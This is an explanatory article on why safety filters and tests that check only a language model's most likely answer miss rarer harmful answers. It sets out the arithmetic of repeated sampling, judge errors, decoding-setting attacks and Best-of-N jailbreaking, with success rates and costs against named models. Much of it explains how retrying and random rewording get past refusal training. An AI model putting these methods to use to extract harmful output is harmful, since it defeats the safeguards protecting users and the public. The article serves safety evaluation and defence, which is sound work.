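# Safety filters and repeated sampling: how checks based on the most likely answer miss rarer harmful ones

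## What does it mean to check only the most likely completion?

Repeated sampling means sending a language model the same request many times and collecting the different answers. A language model is a program that continues a piece of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that their developers have trained to answer most requests and refuse some. Their output is partly random, so the same request may get nine hundred refusals and then a harmful answer.

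Developers guard against harmful answers with safety filters, which check the request or the answer, and with safety tests before release. Many of the tests and some of the filters depend on only the model's most likely answer. Someone who wants a harmful answer can repeat the request, and needs only one of the less likely answers to be harmful.

### From probabilities to text

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Some rule picks a token, the program appends it, and the process repeats until the rule picks a special token that ends the answer. The resulting reply to the prompt is the completion. Its probability is the probability of the first token given the prompt, times that of the second token given the prompt and the first token, and so on to the end.

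Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next token, so a given prompt produces the same completion, or nearly the same, every time. *The Safety Operator* (2026), a study of how models act on safety instructions, repeats even a zero-randomness labelling step five times, partly because small numerical differences remain between servers running the same model. Sampling picks the next token at random according to the probabilities, and each resulting completion is called a draw.

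A setting called temperature makes sampling more or less random. The model computes a raw score u for each token, and at temperature t the probability of a token is exp(u/t) divided by the sum of exp(u/t) over the vocabulary. At t = 1, the model's probabilities are unchanged. Lower temperatures shift probability towards the tokens that were already likely, and higher temperatures make the probabilities more even. *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) explains that sampling becomes greedy decoding as t approaches zero and a uniform choice among all tokens as t approaches infinity.

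Many systems also cut the list of candidates before they sample. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, showed why, using OpenAI's GPT-2. Sampling from the full list gave incoherent text, because tens of thousands of improbable tokens together carry enough probability to turn up now and then, and a bad pick derails what follows. Searching for highly probable text failed the other way and got stuck in repetitive loops. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens at each step and rescales their probabilities to sum to one. Holtzman and colleagues proposed top-p sampling, which keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold, such as 0.9. (That threshold has nothing to do with the harm probability p, which comes up below.)

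### A refusal and a harmful answer in one tree

Take an invented model that answers a dangerous request in two steps. The numbers in brackets are the probabilities at each step.

| First step | Second step | Probability of the whole text | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" (0.500) | "can't" (0.4) | 0.200 | refusal |
| "Sorry" (0.500) | "won't" (0.3) | 0.150 | refusal |
| "Sorry" (0.500) | "unable" (0.3) | 0.150 | refusal |
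| "No" (0.498) | end of answer (0.9) | 0.448 | refusal |
| "No" (0.498) | "way" (0.1) | 0.050 | refusal |
| "Sure" (0.002) | instructions (0.5) | 0.001 | harmful |
| "Sure" (0.002) | safety advice (0.5) | 0.001 | harmless |

Greedy decoding picks "Sorry" and then "can't" every time. Sampling at temperature 1 produces the harmful instructions once in a thousand draws on average. This rate is the prompt's harm probability p, the chance that a single draw is harmful, which equals the sum of the probabilities of all its harmful completions. A real model has an astronomical number of possible completions, so the harmful ones can each have a negligible probability and still add up to a total that is not negligible. A prompt's tail consists of the completions that are improbable, either individually or as a group.

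The greedy text is also not the most probable text in the table. A bare "No" has probability 0.448, more than twice that of "Sorry can't", but greedy decoding misses it because "Sorry" is slightly more probable at the first step. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) works through a similar case with longer sequences, in which choosing a less probable token at the second step leads to a more probable whole. Finding the most probable text is intractable for a real model, and the result might not be useful anyway. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024) cites a study of machine translation in which an exact search often returned an empty text. So by a model's most likely answer, people nearly always mean the greedy one.

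Decoding settings change p a great deal. The harm probability in the table drops from one in a thousand to about four in a million at temperature 0.5, and rises to about 1.5 percent at temperature 2. Top-k with k = 2 and top-p with a threshold of 0.9 both remove the "Sure" branch.

Cutting the candidate list still leaves rare completions possible, because the cut applies to single tokens and a rare completion need not contain a rare token. Ten tokens in a row that each had probability 0.5 form a text with a probability of about one in a thousand, and top-p at 0.9 keeps every one of them. The cut therefore doesn't remove an answer that becomes harmful through a series of ordinary choices.

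### What a check on the likely answer can be

Checking only the most likely completion can refer to different setups, which fail in different ways. In the simplest, developers tune or test a model or filter on greedy completions. For the prompt in the table, such a test produces a refusal, so the probability of harm appears to be zero, and repeating the test gives the same result. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes a real prompt that had a safe greedy completion but several harmful ones among 16 samples. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested five small open models and found this pattern in three of them for most of the harmful requests they tried.

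Comparisons between filters can have the same limit. *AERIC* (2026), which presents a filter that monitors a model's internal state during a dialogue, replays one deterministic completion per prompt to all the filters it compares. This is a sound way to rank the filters because it prevents differences between texts from affecting the comparison. However, it doesn't test how any of the filters would handle completions that the model writes less often.

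A second arrangement is an input filter that reads the request before the model answers and predicts what the model will usually do. Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, trained probes for this purpose. A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input, and theirs used only the activations from the prompt. On a set of malicious and benign prompts, the probes confidently predicted whether the model would refuse or comply in 83 percent of cases, and over 90 percent of those predictions were right.

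For the prompt in the table, a forecast of refusal would be right 998 times in a thousand. That is very accurate by the usual measure, but it becomes a problem if a system lets the request through because it expects a refusal. A probe could in principle report the small probability that the model doesn't refuse, but a yes-or-no decision discards that information. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) similarly distinguishes predicting properties of the current run, which existing probes do, from learning how behaviour varies over reruns.

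In *ForeSight*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) made the forecast one step later, from the model's internal state just after the first token of the answer. That helps with the table, since the state after "Sure" differs from the state after "Sorry". But the forecast still cannot determine whether "Sure" will lead to instructions or to safety advice, because that depends on a token that has not been sampled yet. Wang and colleagues also took their training labels from one complete answer per prompt, so a prompt with a small probability of harm would nearly always have been labeled harmless.

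Many input filters judge the request itself without predicting the model's answer. When such a filter blocks a dangerous request, it prevents every possible completion, including the rare harmful ones. But it also blocks requests the model would have handled safely. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) gave about 6,000 prompts to seven open models. About 53 percent of the prompts were labeled malicious, though for many of them the label meant an attempt to override the system's instructions. Only 8.5 percent got a harmful answer from any of the models.

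Mishra and colleagues then tested five classifiers with and without the answer, on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing scores about 0.04. The classifiers scored between 0.05 and 0.51 from the prompt alone, and between 0.65 and 0.885 when they also saw the answer. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of seeing the answer, because all five had been trained with answers in view. The 8.5 percent is best read as a minimum, because each model answered each prompt only once, and a prompt with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a harmful answer would almost certainly have counted as safe.

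An output filter, by contrast, reads the completion before or while the user receives it. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) describes the common layout, with one filter before the model and another after it. If a draw takes the "Sure" branch, the output filter checks that text, so it sees rare completions too. Whether it recognises the harmful ones depends on the examples its developers tuned it on. The usual measure is the miss rate, which *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kuamr, Birur and colleagues, 2025) defines as the probability that the filter accepts a text given that the text is harmful.

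In *HaloGuard 2.0*, Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) describe a problem with their filter's tuning examples. The filter, made by Astroware AI, scores an answer token by token as the model writes it. In the first training set, 141,599 of 144,721 unsafe answers were harmful from the first token. Because a filter could do well on this set by judging only the prompt, this one learned to ignore the answer. When Lenin and colleagues gave it pairs of one safe and one unsafe answer to the same prompt, it handled 13.9 percent of the pairs correctly. They then added 106,043 corrective examples, of which about half were unsafe, and half of the unsafe ones turned harmful only partway through. The filter's average score on six benchmarks rose from 72.8 to 83.6 out of 100, on a measure that combines missed harm and false alarms.

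An output filter can, in effect, become a prompt filter. A decent average score can hide other gaps too. Lenin and colleagues point out that a filter that waits for a long run of suspicious tokens cannot fire on a very short harmful answer, and that this barely affects benchmark scores because such answers are rare in most test sets. A miss rate is an average over the texts the testers collected, so if they collected typical harmful answers, it is a poor guide to how often the filter misses untypical ones.

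### An attacker who can ask again

The attacker in this setting, like an ordinary user, can send requests and read replies but cannot alter the model or the filters. The attacker can make N attempts, either repeating the same request or rewording it, and can recognise when one succeeds.

An attacker can easily tell an answer from a refusal, but may lack the expertise to tell correct dangerous instructions from plausible but wrong ones. An attacker without that expertise gains less from a thousand draws than the arithmetic below suggests.

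Suppose each attempt is a fresh draw with harm probability p. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the draws are independent, all N fail with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times, which is (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one success is whatever remains:

1 − (1 − p)^N

For the prompt in the table, each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.001, or 0.1 percent. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999^100, or 9.5 percent, in a hundred attempts and 63.2 percent in a thousand. It first exceeds 50 percent at attempt 693. When the number of attempts N is small enough that N × p is small, the chance is close to N × p, so doubling the attempts roughly doubles the risk.

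An output filter lowers the probability that each attempt succeeds, but the calculation for repeated attempts stays the same. If the filter misses a tenth of the harmful completions of this prompt, p falls from 0.001 to 0.0001, and the probability of at least one success in a thousand attempts falls from 63.2 percent to 9.5 percent. Some filters also sample their verdicts at random, so a retry can succeed because the filter passes a completion it might have blocked on another attempt.

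The formula assumes that p stays the same and that attempts do not influence each other. Rewording the prompt breaks the first assumption because every wording has its own p. Retrying within a single conversation breaks the second if the model's earlier refusals remain in its input. The formula does not apply to unchanged repeats under greedy decoding, because the same text comes back each time, apart from the small server differences mentioned above.

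Ordinary traffic also amounts to repeated sampling, so rare harmful outputs can appear without an attacker. Angell and colleagues give the example of a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, and calculate one harmful output a day. That is correct as an average, but the chance of at least one on a given day is about 63 percent.

### From the worst of 25 to a single greedy answer

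Researchers were scoring models over many samples before it became common to check only the most likely completion. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) collected 100,000 sentence openings from web text and had five models continue each one 25 times, using top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.9. Perspective API, an automated detector, scored every continuation from 0 to 1 for toxicity, meaning rude or disrespectful language.

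They reported two figures. The first was the highest toxicity score among each prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over prompts, which the Allen Institute for AI describes on the project's page as a "worst-case scenario". The second was the share of prompts with at least one continuation scoring 0.5 or more. This is the same measure as a success rate at N = 25, although no attacker was involved.

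GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model at the time, scored 0.50 on non-toxic prompts. If every prompt had been equally likely to lead to toxic text, a toxicity rate of only 2.7 percent per draw would have produced that score. A test with one draw per prompt would then have turned up nothing toxic for about 97 percent of the prompts.

Three years later, *LLaMA* (2023), the report on Meta's first LLaMA models, used the same 100,000 prompts with one greedy continuation each and averaged the scores. The averages ranged from 0.081 to 0.141. These are lower than the 2020 figures, but the two aren't directly comparable because the 2020 figures were based on the worst of 25 continuations per prompt. The report includes a warning that sampling strategies differ between studies. *DecodingTrust* (2023), a broad assessment of the GPT models, still used 25 continuations per prompt.

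Tests of whether models comply with harmful requests also used greedy decoding. *HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark that compared 18 attack methods on 33 models, found that the length of the generated answer alone could shift measured success rates by up to 30 percent. To make results comparable, it fixed the length at 512 tokens and specified greedy decoding. There are good reasons to use greedy decoding, since a result takes only one generation and another laboratory can repeat it almost exactly.

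Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) made the main critique in *Position: LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, which first appeared in March 2025 and was later published at a machine learning conference. They called greedy decoding "currently the dominant setup" in research on attacks and objected that deployed chatbots sample their answers. A model that looks robust under greedy decoding may still produce harmful text a significant fraction of the time in use. Conversely, an attack that works on the greedy answer may not work reliably under sampling. Beyer and colleagues recommended drawing several completions under realistic settings and judging each one separately.

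Beyer and colleagues also wanted a clear separation between attacks that test one final prompt once and attacks that keep trying until something works. Repeated attempts introduce their own bias because the judge, the model or rule that labels completions as harmful, sometimes mislabels a harmless one, and each attempt gives it another chance to do so. By the formula above, a judge that wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless texts would report a success for 63 percent of requests after a thousand attempts, even if the model never produced anything harmful. They advised checking apparent successes by hand, which seems like a minimum requirement for claims about rare events.

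Evaluations in 2026 vary in how they sample outputs. Angell and colleagues observe that existing evaluations take only one or a few outputs per request. *When Choices Become Risks* (2026), a study of harmful requests in multiple-choice form, sets the temperature to zero wherever it can "to reduce sampling variance", but an attacker who retries exploits that variance. *The Safety Operator* samples several completions per prompt, at temperature 0.7 and with a top-p cut-off of 0.95. Those settings would never reach the harmful branch in the table above, so a sampled test can also miss what a service running at temperature 1 without a cut-off would eventually produce.

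## How many harmful answers does a greedy test miss?

Angell and colleagues tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark for testing whether models refuse. One example is how to write a deceptive email that tricks people into revealing their banking details. None of the requests used a jailbreak, which is wording designed to get around a model's safety training. Each model answered every request once with greedy decoding and then 10,000 times at temperature 1.

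That came to more than three million answers per model, too many to read, so Angell and colleagues graded them with StrongREJECT's judge, a small language model trained to rate how much an answer helps with the request. The judge gives each answer a score of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and Angell and colleagues counted 0.75 and above as harmful.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 draws |
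|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Olmo-3-7B gave a harmful answer to one request in the greedy test and to about 56 requests in the 10,000 draws. The increase is smallest for Llama-3.2-1B, at about six times, but only because that model already gave harmful greedy answers to 52 of the 313 requests.

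The cut-off of 0.75 includes fairly weak help. Angell and colleagues print two answers from Llama-3.1-8B to a request about forging a passport. One is a refusal, and the other, which scored 0.75, warns that forgery is illegal and then begins a list of general steps. The right-hand column therefore counts requests that the model went along with at least once, even if it never gave instructions that work.

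In another respect the column is too low, because 10,000 draws can miss rare harmful answers. A request with a harm probability of one in 100,000 has only about a 10 percent chance of producing a harmful answer in that many draws. Olmo-3-7B gave no harmful answer to about 82 percent of the requests, but 10,000 draws without a harmful answer rule out only harm probabilities above about 0.0003, at 95 percent confidence.

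The number of draws also changed which model looked safer. With few draws per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B did, but after about 1,000 draws the order reversed. This can happen when two models spread their risk differently across requests. Suppose that, out of 100 requests, model A has p = 0.01 for 30, model B has p = 0.0005 for 60, and both have p = 0 for the rest. After ten draws per request, A will have given harmful answers to about three requests and B probably to none. After 10,000 draws, A will have done so for 30 requests and B for nearly 60. Both rankings are correct for their number of draws, but the one from ten draws is a poor guide to what a persistent attacker would find.

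Angell and colleagues changed both the decoding rule and the number of answers. The number probably matters more, since a single answer at temperature 1 would also have missed nearly all the rare cases. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) varied only the number in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*. They ran 5,694 prompts from AIR-Bench, another safety benchmark, on two small open models, sampling five answers per prompt and then 150 in a separate run.

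For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of unsafe answers barely moved, from 7.50 to 7.54 percent, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe answer doubled, from 771 to 1,554. For Google's Gemma 3n E4B, the share stayed at 0.63 percent while the number of prompts rose from 84 to 290. Five draws for each of 5,694 prompts make 28,470 answers, enough to estimate the average rate quite precisely. But with only five answers per prompt, a developer may still not know which prompts can produce unsafe answers, or how many can.

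### What three samples can and cannot settle

Testers are usually advised to make a safety test more reliable by taking a few samples instead of one. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested how much that helps. Four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers whose count roughly measures a model's size) answered 876 harmful prompts 20 times each, using five random seeds, which fix the random choices in a run, at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. A judge sorted the answers into refusals, partial help and full compliance. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 percent of the prompts got more than one kind of answer.

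Larsen then treated the most common label among a prompt's 20 answers as the correct one and checked how often a smaller sample gave the same label. One answer matched it 92.4 percent of the time, three answers 95.0 percent and ten answers 97.8 percent. These figures are slightly too high, because the small samples came from the same 20 answers that set the correct label. Larsen recommended at least three samples per prompt for benchmarks and ten or more for deployment decisions.

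Three samples help with borderline requests. In Larsen's data, these were mostly requests for copyrighted text. Labels were unstable for 89 percent of those prompts, and the models complied almost half the time. Suppose a model complies with a request in 20 percent of draws. A single answer matches the majority label 80 percent of the time, and the majority of three answers matches it about 90 percent of the time. The model also has about an even chance of complying at least once in three draws, which would alert a tester to the problem.

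For a request with p = 0.001, the majority label is "refusal", and a single answer matches that label 999 times in 1,000. By Larsen's measure, a single-answer test therefore handles this request almost perfectly, although an attacker with a thousand attempts would succeed more often than not. The measure is reasonable for describing a model's usual behaviour, but it misses harmful answers that are far from being the majority.

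Counting any harmful answer, instead of taking the majority, doesn't rescue a small sample either:

| Draws | Chance of at least one harmful answer, p = 0.3 | p = 0.05 | p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 5% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 66% | 14% | 0.3% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 64% | 2% |
| 3,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 95% |

If a request gets three harmless answers, a tester can rule out only harm probabilities above 63 percent, at 95 percent confidence. If the probability of a harmful answer is 0.001, even Larsen's full set of 20 answers would include no harmful ones about 98 percent of the time.

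The same limit affects Larsen's estimate of what retrying achieves. Among prompts where at least one of the 20 answers complied, the median number of attempts needed to get compliance was two. But this group leaves out nearly all the prompts that would take hundreds of attempts, because they rarely produce a compliant answer in only 20.

Larsen also found that greedy answers can vary between runs. At temperature 0, Llama 3.1 8B produced identical text across seeds for 73 percent of the prompts and Qwen 2.5 7B for 18 percent. The variation probably came from small numerical differences of the kind mentioned earlier. Most changes were harmless rewordings, but for between 5 and 12 percent of prompts, the answer's label changed across the five greedy runs, for example from a refusal to partial help. A user who retries a refused prompt may therefore get some help even when a service runs at temperature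 0.

*An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) reports that much of the rise in observed harmful behaviour comes between a small and a moderate number of samples, and concludes that a moderate number is often enough to reveal most of what is "practically observable". That may hold for an auditor with a fixed budget who wants to know whether a model has serious problems. But a moderate sample would miss the ranking reversal between Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, which appeared only after about 1,000 draws. What is practically observable also depends on who is looking, because an attacker with an automated script can draw more samples than many test budgets allow.

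### Decoding settings as a weakness

The idea that sampling can undo safety training is older than these experiments. In *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation*, Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2023) did not change the harmful requests, but searched over decoding settings such as temperature. According to Angell and colleagues, this was enough to get harmful answers from the models. The attack is practical against open models because anyone who runs one can choose its decoding settings, but it applies less directly to a hosted chatbot whose operator fixes them.

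Newer open models still have this weakness to some degree. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) gave 2,650 prompts to seven models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, including some released in 2026. They then sampled ten answers from each model to every prompt it had refused under greedy decoding. At temperature 1, the share of these prompts that got at least one coherent answer that was not a refusal ranged from 3 percent for Llama-3.1-8B to 17 percent for Qwen2.5-7B. At temperature 2, it ranged from 14.5 to 38 percent.

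These figures measure lost refusals, not harm. About half of the 2,650 prompts were ones that a model should answer, so some of the lost refusals were corrections of an overcautious model. Howard and colleagues checked harm separately, using prompts that the models had answered harmlessly under greedy decoding. At temperature 2, between 0.7 and 1.4 percent of the draws for these prompts were harmful, which they describe as a low risk. The risk is low for a single answer, but if the harm were spread evenly over the prompts, between half and three quarters of them would produce at least one harmful answer within 100 draws. The harm is probably concentrated in fewer prompts, which would make that share smaller.

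Studies disagree about how much temperature alone matters. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) found that harmful answers to jailbreak prompts became markedly more common above a temperature of 0.8, while loosening the top-p and top-k limits had a milder effect. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) found little change between temperatures of 0 and 0.8 in three of four models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. In the fourth, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, the failure rate fell from about 8 to 3 percent as the temperature rose. But Broadwater counted incoherent text as a failure, and 6 percent of that model's answers at temperature 0 were incoherent. Larsen, too, found that Llama 3.1 8B complied least often at temperature 1.

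The disagreement probably arises because a higher temperature shifts probability away from a model's most likely answer, whatever that answer is. This makes compliance more likely for requests the model nearly always refuses, and refusal or nonsense more likely for requests it nearly always complies with. An average over both kinds of request can stay flat while the number of requests with some chance of a harmful answer goes up, so a flat average doesn't show that raising the temperature is safe.

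### When the judge makes mistakes

All these counts depend on a judge, which produces more false alarms as the number of draws grows. In the earlier example, a judge that wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of harmless answers made 63 percent of requests look harmful after 1,000 draws. After 10,000 draws, almost every request would look harmful, with an average of ten false alarms each.

A false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent would be good by current standards. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran several automatic judges on 1,040 answers that one of the researchers had also labelled by hand. The human labeller found that 992 were not successful attacks. Of those, the classifier from the HarmBench benchmark wrongly flagged 6, Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 20, and a simple search for refusal phrases flagged 27. Even the lowest of these rates, 0.6 percent, would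 produce at least one false alarm for about 45 percent of requests after 100 draws. Some of the disagreements are about definitions, such as whether an obviously absurd fake news story counts as misinformation, but they would still accumulate in the same way.

A uniform false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent could not account for the whole result of Angell and colleagues. At that rate, the judge would have flagged nearly every request for every model, but it flagged only 17.9 percent for Olmo-3-7B. It probably flagged so few because nearly all of that model's answers were plain refusals, which a judge seldom mistakes for anything else. The results of Broadwater and Broadwater are also evidence against a uniform rate of 0.1 percent. At that rate, their judge would have flagged about 14 percent of the Gemma prompts within 150 draws, but it flagged 5 percent, even though it agreed with a human reader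 on only 80 percent of 200 answers.

But a much smaller error rate would be enough to produce these results. If the judge wrongly flagged one answer in 50,000, it would produce the 17.9 percent for Olmo-3-7B even if no answer were harmful. An error rate of about one in 7,400 would produce the 74.0 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. To show that a judge's false-alarm rate is below one in 50,000, someone would have to check roughly 150,000 harmless answers and find no false alarms. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that their judge is a possible source of error.

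In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn and colleagues (2026) had people relabel 6,642 answers that the StrongREJECT judge had marked as harmful. The human labelers judged only 1,437 of them (22 percent) harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers, but its description of the scores agrees with the counts.) Angell and colleagues used the same judge with effectively the same cut-off. However, most of the relabeled answers came from attacks that alter the prompt, sometimes by randomly changing characters, which can produce garbled answers that confuse a judge. Angell and colleagues sent unaltered requests, so the judge may have been more accurate on their answers.

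Suppose, though, that only 22 percent of the flagged answers in the 10,000-draw experiment were really harmful. A request with one flagged answer would then have a 22 percent chance of having produced a harmful one. With ten flagged answers, the chance of at least one being harmful would be 91 percent if the judge's mistakes were independent. They probably aren't, since the judge can repeat the same mistake on some requests. Even so, the totals are more trustworthy for requests with many flagged answers than for those with one or two in 10,000. The greedy test and the repeated test differ most on these rarest cases.

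Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, reached a more favourable conclusion about repeated sampling. Two people checked 400 answers that the StrongREJECT judge had flagged, some from greedy decoding and some from runs in which only one of the sampled answers was flagged. After correcting for the judge's mistakes, the researchers found that false alarms often distorted the sampling results less than the greedy ones, because most sampling runs contained several harmful answers, so a single mistake did not change the outcome. This reasoning works for attacks that succeed often, but gives little reassurance about a request for which the judge flagged one answer in 10,000.

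The most useful check on plain repeated requests is an October 2026 benchmarking study. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 harmful requests, unchanged, to Llama 2-7B, an open model from 2023, and drew 100 answers to each. They used a temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a popular program for running open models. They then scored the same experiment in several ways:

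| Method of scoring | Requests with at least one success in 100 draws |
|---|---|
| No listed refusal phrase in the answer | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 80% |
| Language model following StrongREJECT's grading instructions | 50% |
| Informal manual review | about 42% |

The 100 percent figure means only that each request got at least one answer without a listed refusal phrase. Some of the answers were incoherent text containing words from the request. Searching for refusal phrases doesn't distinguish such text from compliance, so sampling more answers will also increase the amount of incoherent text counted as success.

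With one answer per request, the first three methods had all given 0 percent for the same model and requests. So if the manual review is roughly right, repetition alone raised the rate from zero to about 42 percent. Nguyen and colleagues treat the manual figure as an informal observation because one author judged the answers without written criteria. The manual figure is close to the model judge's 50 percent, differing by about four requests out of 50, and they report that the two largely agreed on individual cases.

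The draws also used a top-k limit of 40 and a top-p threshold of 0.9, so cutting off improbable tokens did not prevent the harmful answers. The model judge might not agree as well with the manual review at 10,000 draws, because it would have a hundred times as many chances to make a mistake. If the model being tested also refused more firmly than Llama 2-7B, it would give fewer harmful answers, and mistakes would make up a larger share of the answers judged harmful.

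## What does an attacker gain by retrying?

Most of the experiments above sent the same request repeatedly, but an attacker can also change the request a little before each attempt. Resending the same request relies on the model randomly sampling a harmful answer, while changing it relies on finding a wording that makes such an answer more likely.

### Redrawing and rewording

Redrawing means sampling another completion from the same prompt, so the harm probability p stays the same. Rewording here means changing the prompt in any way that leaves the request understandable. Each version has its own harm probability, so the result depends on which version the attacker tries as well as on which completion is sampled.

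Suppose that one altered version in ten has p = 0.01 and the rest have p = 0, which makes the average 0.001. An attacker who picks one version at random and draws from it 1,000 times succeeds about 10 percent of the time, because nine versions in ten never work. An attacker who tries 1,000 different versions once each succeeds about 63 percent of the time. For N randomly chosen versions with M draws from each, the chance of at least one success is

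1 − [average of (1 − p)^M]^N

where the average runs over all possible versions. For a fixed total number of draws, spreading them over more versions never lowers this chance, and it helps most when the versions differ widely. If they all have the same p, it makes no difference.

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) measured both kinds of retrying on five small open models. The first few extra draws from one version helped about as much as the same number of new versions. In the four models with safety training, judging by the fitted figures, redrawing seems to become less useful after somewhere between two and fifteen draws. Biroli made most of the alterations inside the model, which users of a hosted chatbot can't do, but found the same general pattern with changes to the text.

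Some retries only repeat an earlier attempt. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, found this problem in their own experiment. One set of 100 attempts used the same prompt at temperature 0, so it was a single attempt copied 100 times. They reran everything at temperature 1 and now recommend counting the distinct answers.

### What one success costs

An attacker with a single question needs only one harmful answer, so the method doesn't have to work reliably. If every attempt has the same probability p of producing a harmful answer, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average, or 1,000 when p = 0.001. The attacker can ignore the refusals, losing only time and fees.

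An attacker still has to find the successful answer among the failures, but an automatic judge can do most of the sorting. The most accurate judge that Wan and colleagues tested wrongly flagged 0.6 percent of unsuccessful answers, which would mean about 60 false alarms in 10,000 attempts. That many could ruin a researcher's estimate of how often a rare event happens, but an attacker would only have to read 60 useless answers.

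Some security tests look for jailbreaks that work reliably. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) searched for "universal" jailbreaks, which had to succeed more than 75 percent of the time in at least one field, such as chemical weapons or hacking. Finding one by random search cost about $58 on xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found none on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model could pass this test and still give a harmful answer once in a thousand attempts. But at that rate, someone with 50 questions would need about 50,000 attempts to get them all answered, and might do better to look for a reliable jailbreak first.

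Companies set quotas and rate limits, and repeated harmful requests can lead to warnings or a suspended account, so fees may not be the main limit on retrying. He, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fair ASR* that attacks on hosted models should be compared by the number of requests they send to the target.

### Best-of-N jailbreaking

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known attack that combines rewording a request with sampling new answers. The program makes small random changes to a request, sends it, and has another model grade the answer. It repeats this until an answer is graded as harmful or it has made N attempts. No attempt uses the results of earlier ones.

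Hughes and colleagues tested 159 HarmBench requests at temperature 1, with up to 10,000 attempts per request for text and 7,200 for requests shown as images. They also adapted the attack to speech, with up to 7,200 attempts. They checked the flagged answers by hand.

| Model | Text | Images | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89% | 56% | 71% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78% | 33% | no audio input |
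| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50% | 25% | 59% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had given a harmful answer to 0.6 percent of the requests when asked each one once, unaltered, and Gemini 1.5 Pro had given none. The researchers had turned off Gemini's optional safety filter, as an attacker would. The success rate rose with more attempts, roughly along a power law, and many successes came early. A run with 100 attempts per request reached a 50 percent success rate on GPT-4o and cost $9. Zhang and colleagues repeated the attack on three small open models without added defences. Among the requests that succeeded within 100 attempts, the median first success came after 11 to 25.

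Hughes and colleagues also compared Best-of-N, which rewords requests, with redrawing answers to unchanged requests on the three models in the table. With 500 text attempts each, Best-of-N succeeded for between 24 and 68 percent of the requests, depending on the model. This was 3.5 to 22 times the rate for redrawing alone, which therefore succeeded for roughly 3 to 19 percent.

Hughes and colleagues then sent altered prompts that had succeeded another 100 times each. On average, only 30 percent of the new answers to text prompts were harmful, compared with 25 percent for images and 15 percent for audio. They conclude that the attack exploits randomness and doesn't find reliable jailbreaks.

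Altered versions of a request also seem to differ greatly in how often they produce harmful answers. Half of the requests to GPT-4o never succeeded in 100 attempts, so a typical altered version of those requests probably had about a 1 percent chance or less of producing a harmful answer. Yet the versions that had succeeded on GPT-4o worked again 24 percent of the time. Easy requests raise that average, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many successes depended on the particular version as well as on chance.

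This also explains why greedy decoding is a weak defence against the attack. At temperature 0, resending unchanged text requests 500 times achieved almost nothing, but Best-of-N still worked because each altered prompt has its own greedy answer. Its success rate on text fell by only 0.7 percentage points for Claude 3 Opus, but by 27.7 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

### Results on newer models

The 2024 figures are for models that have since been replaced. The 2025 version of Hughes and colleagues' *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* reports that the attack also works on OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers. A reply to the paper's announcement on the LessWrong forum gives a success rate of 69.2 percent for the smaller o1-mini after 3,000 attempts, compared with nearly 90 percent for GPT-4o-mini.

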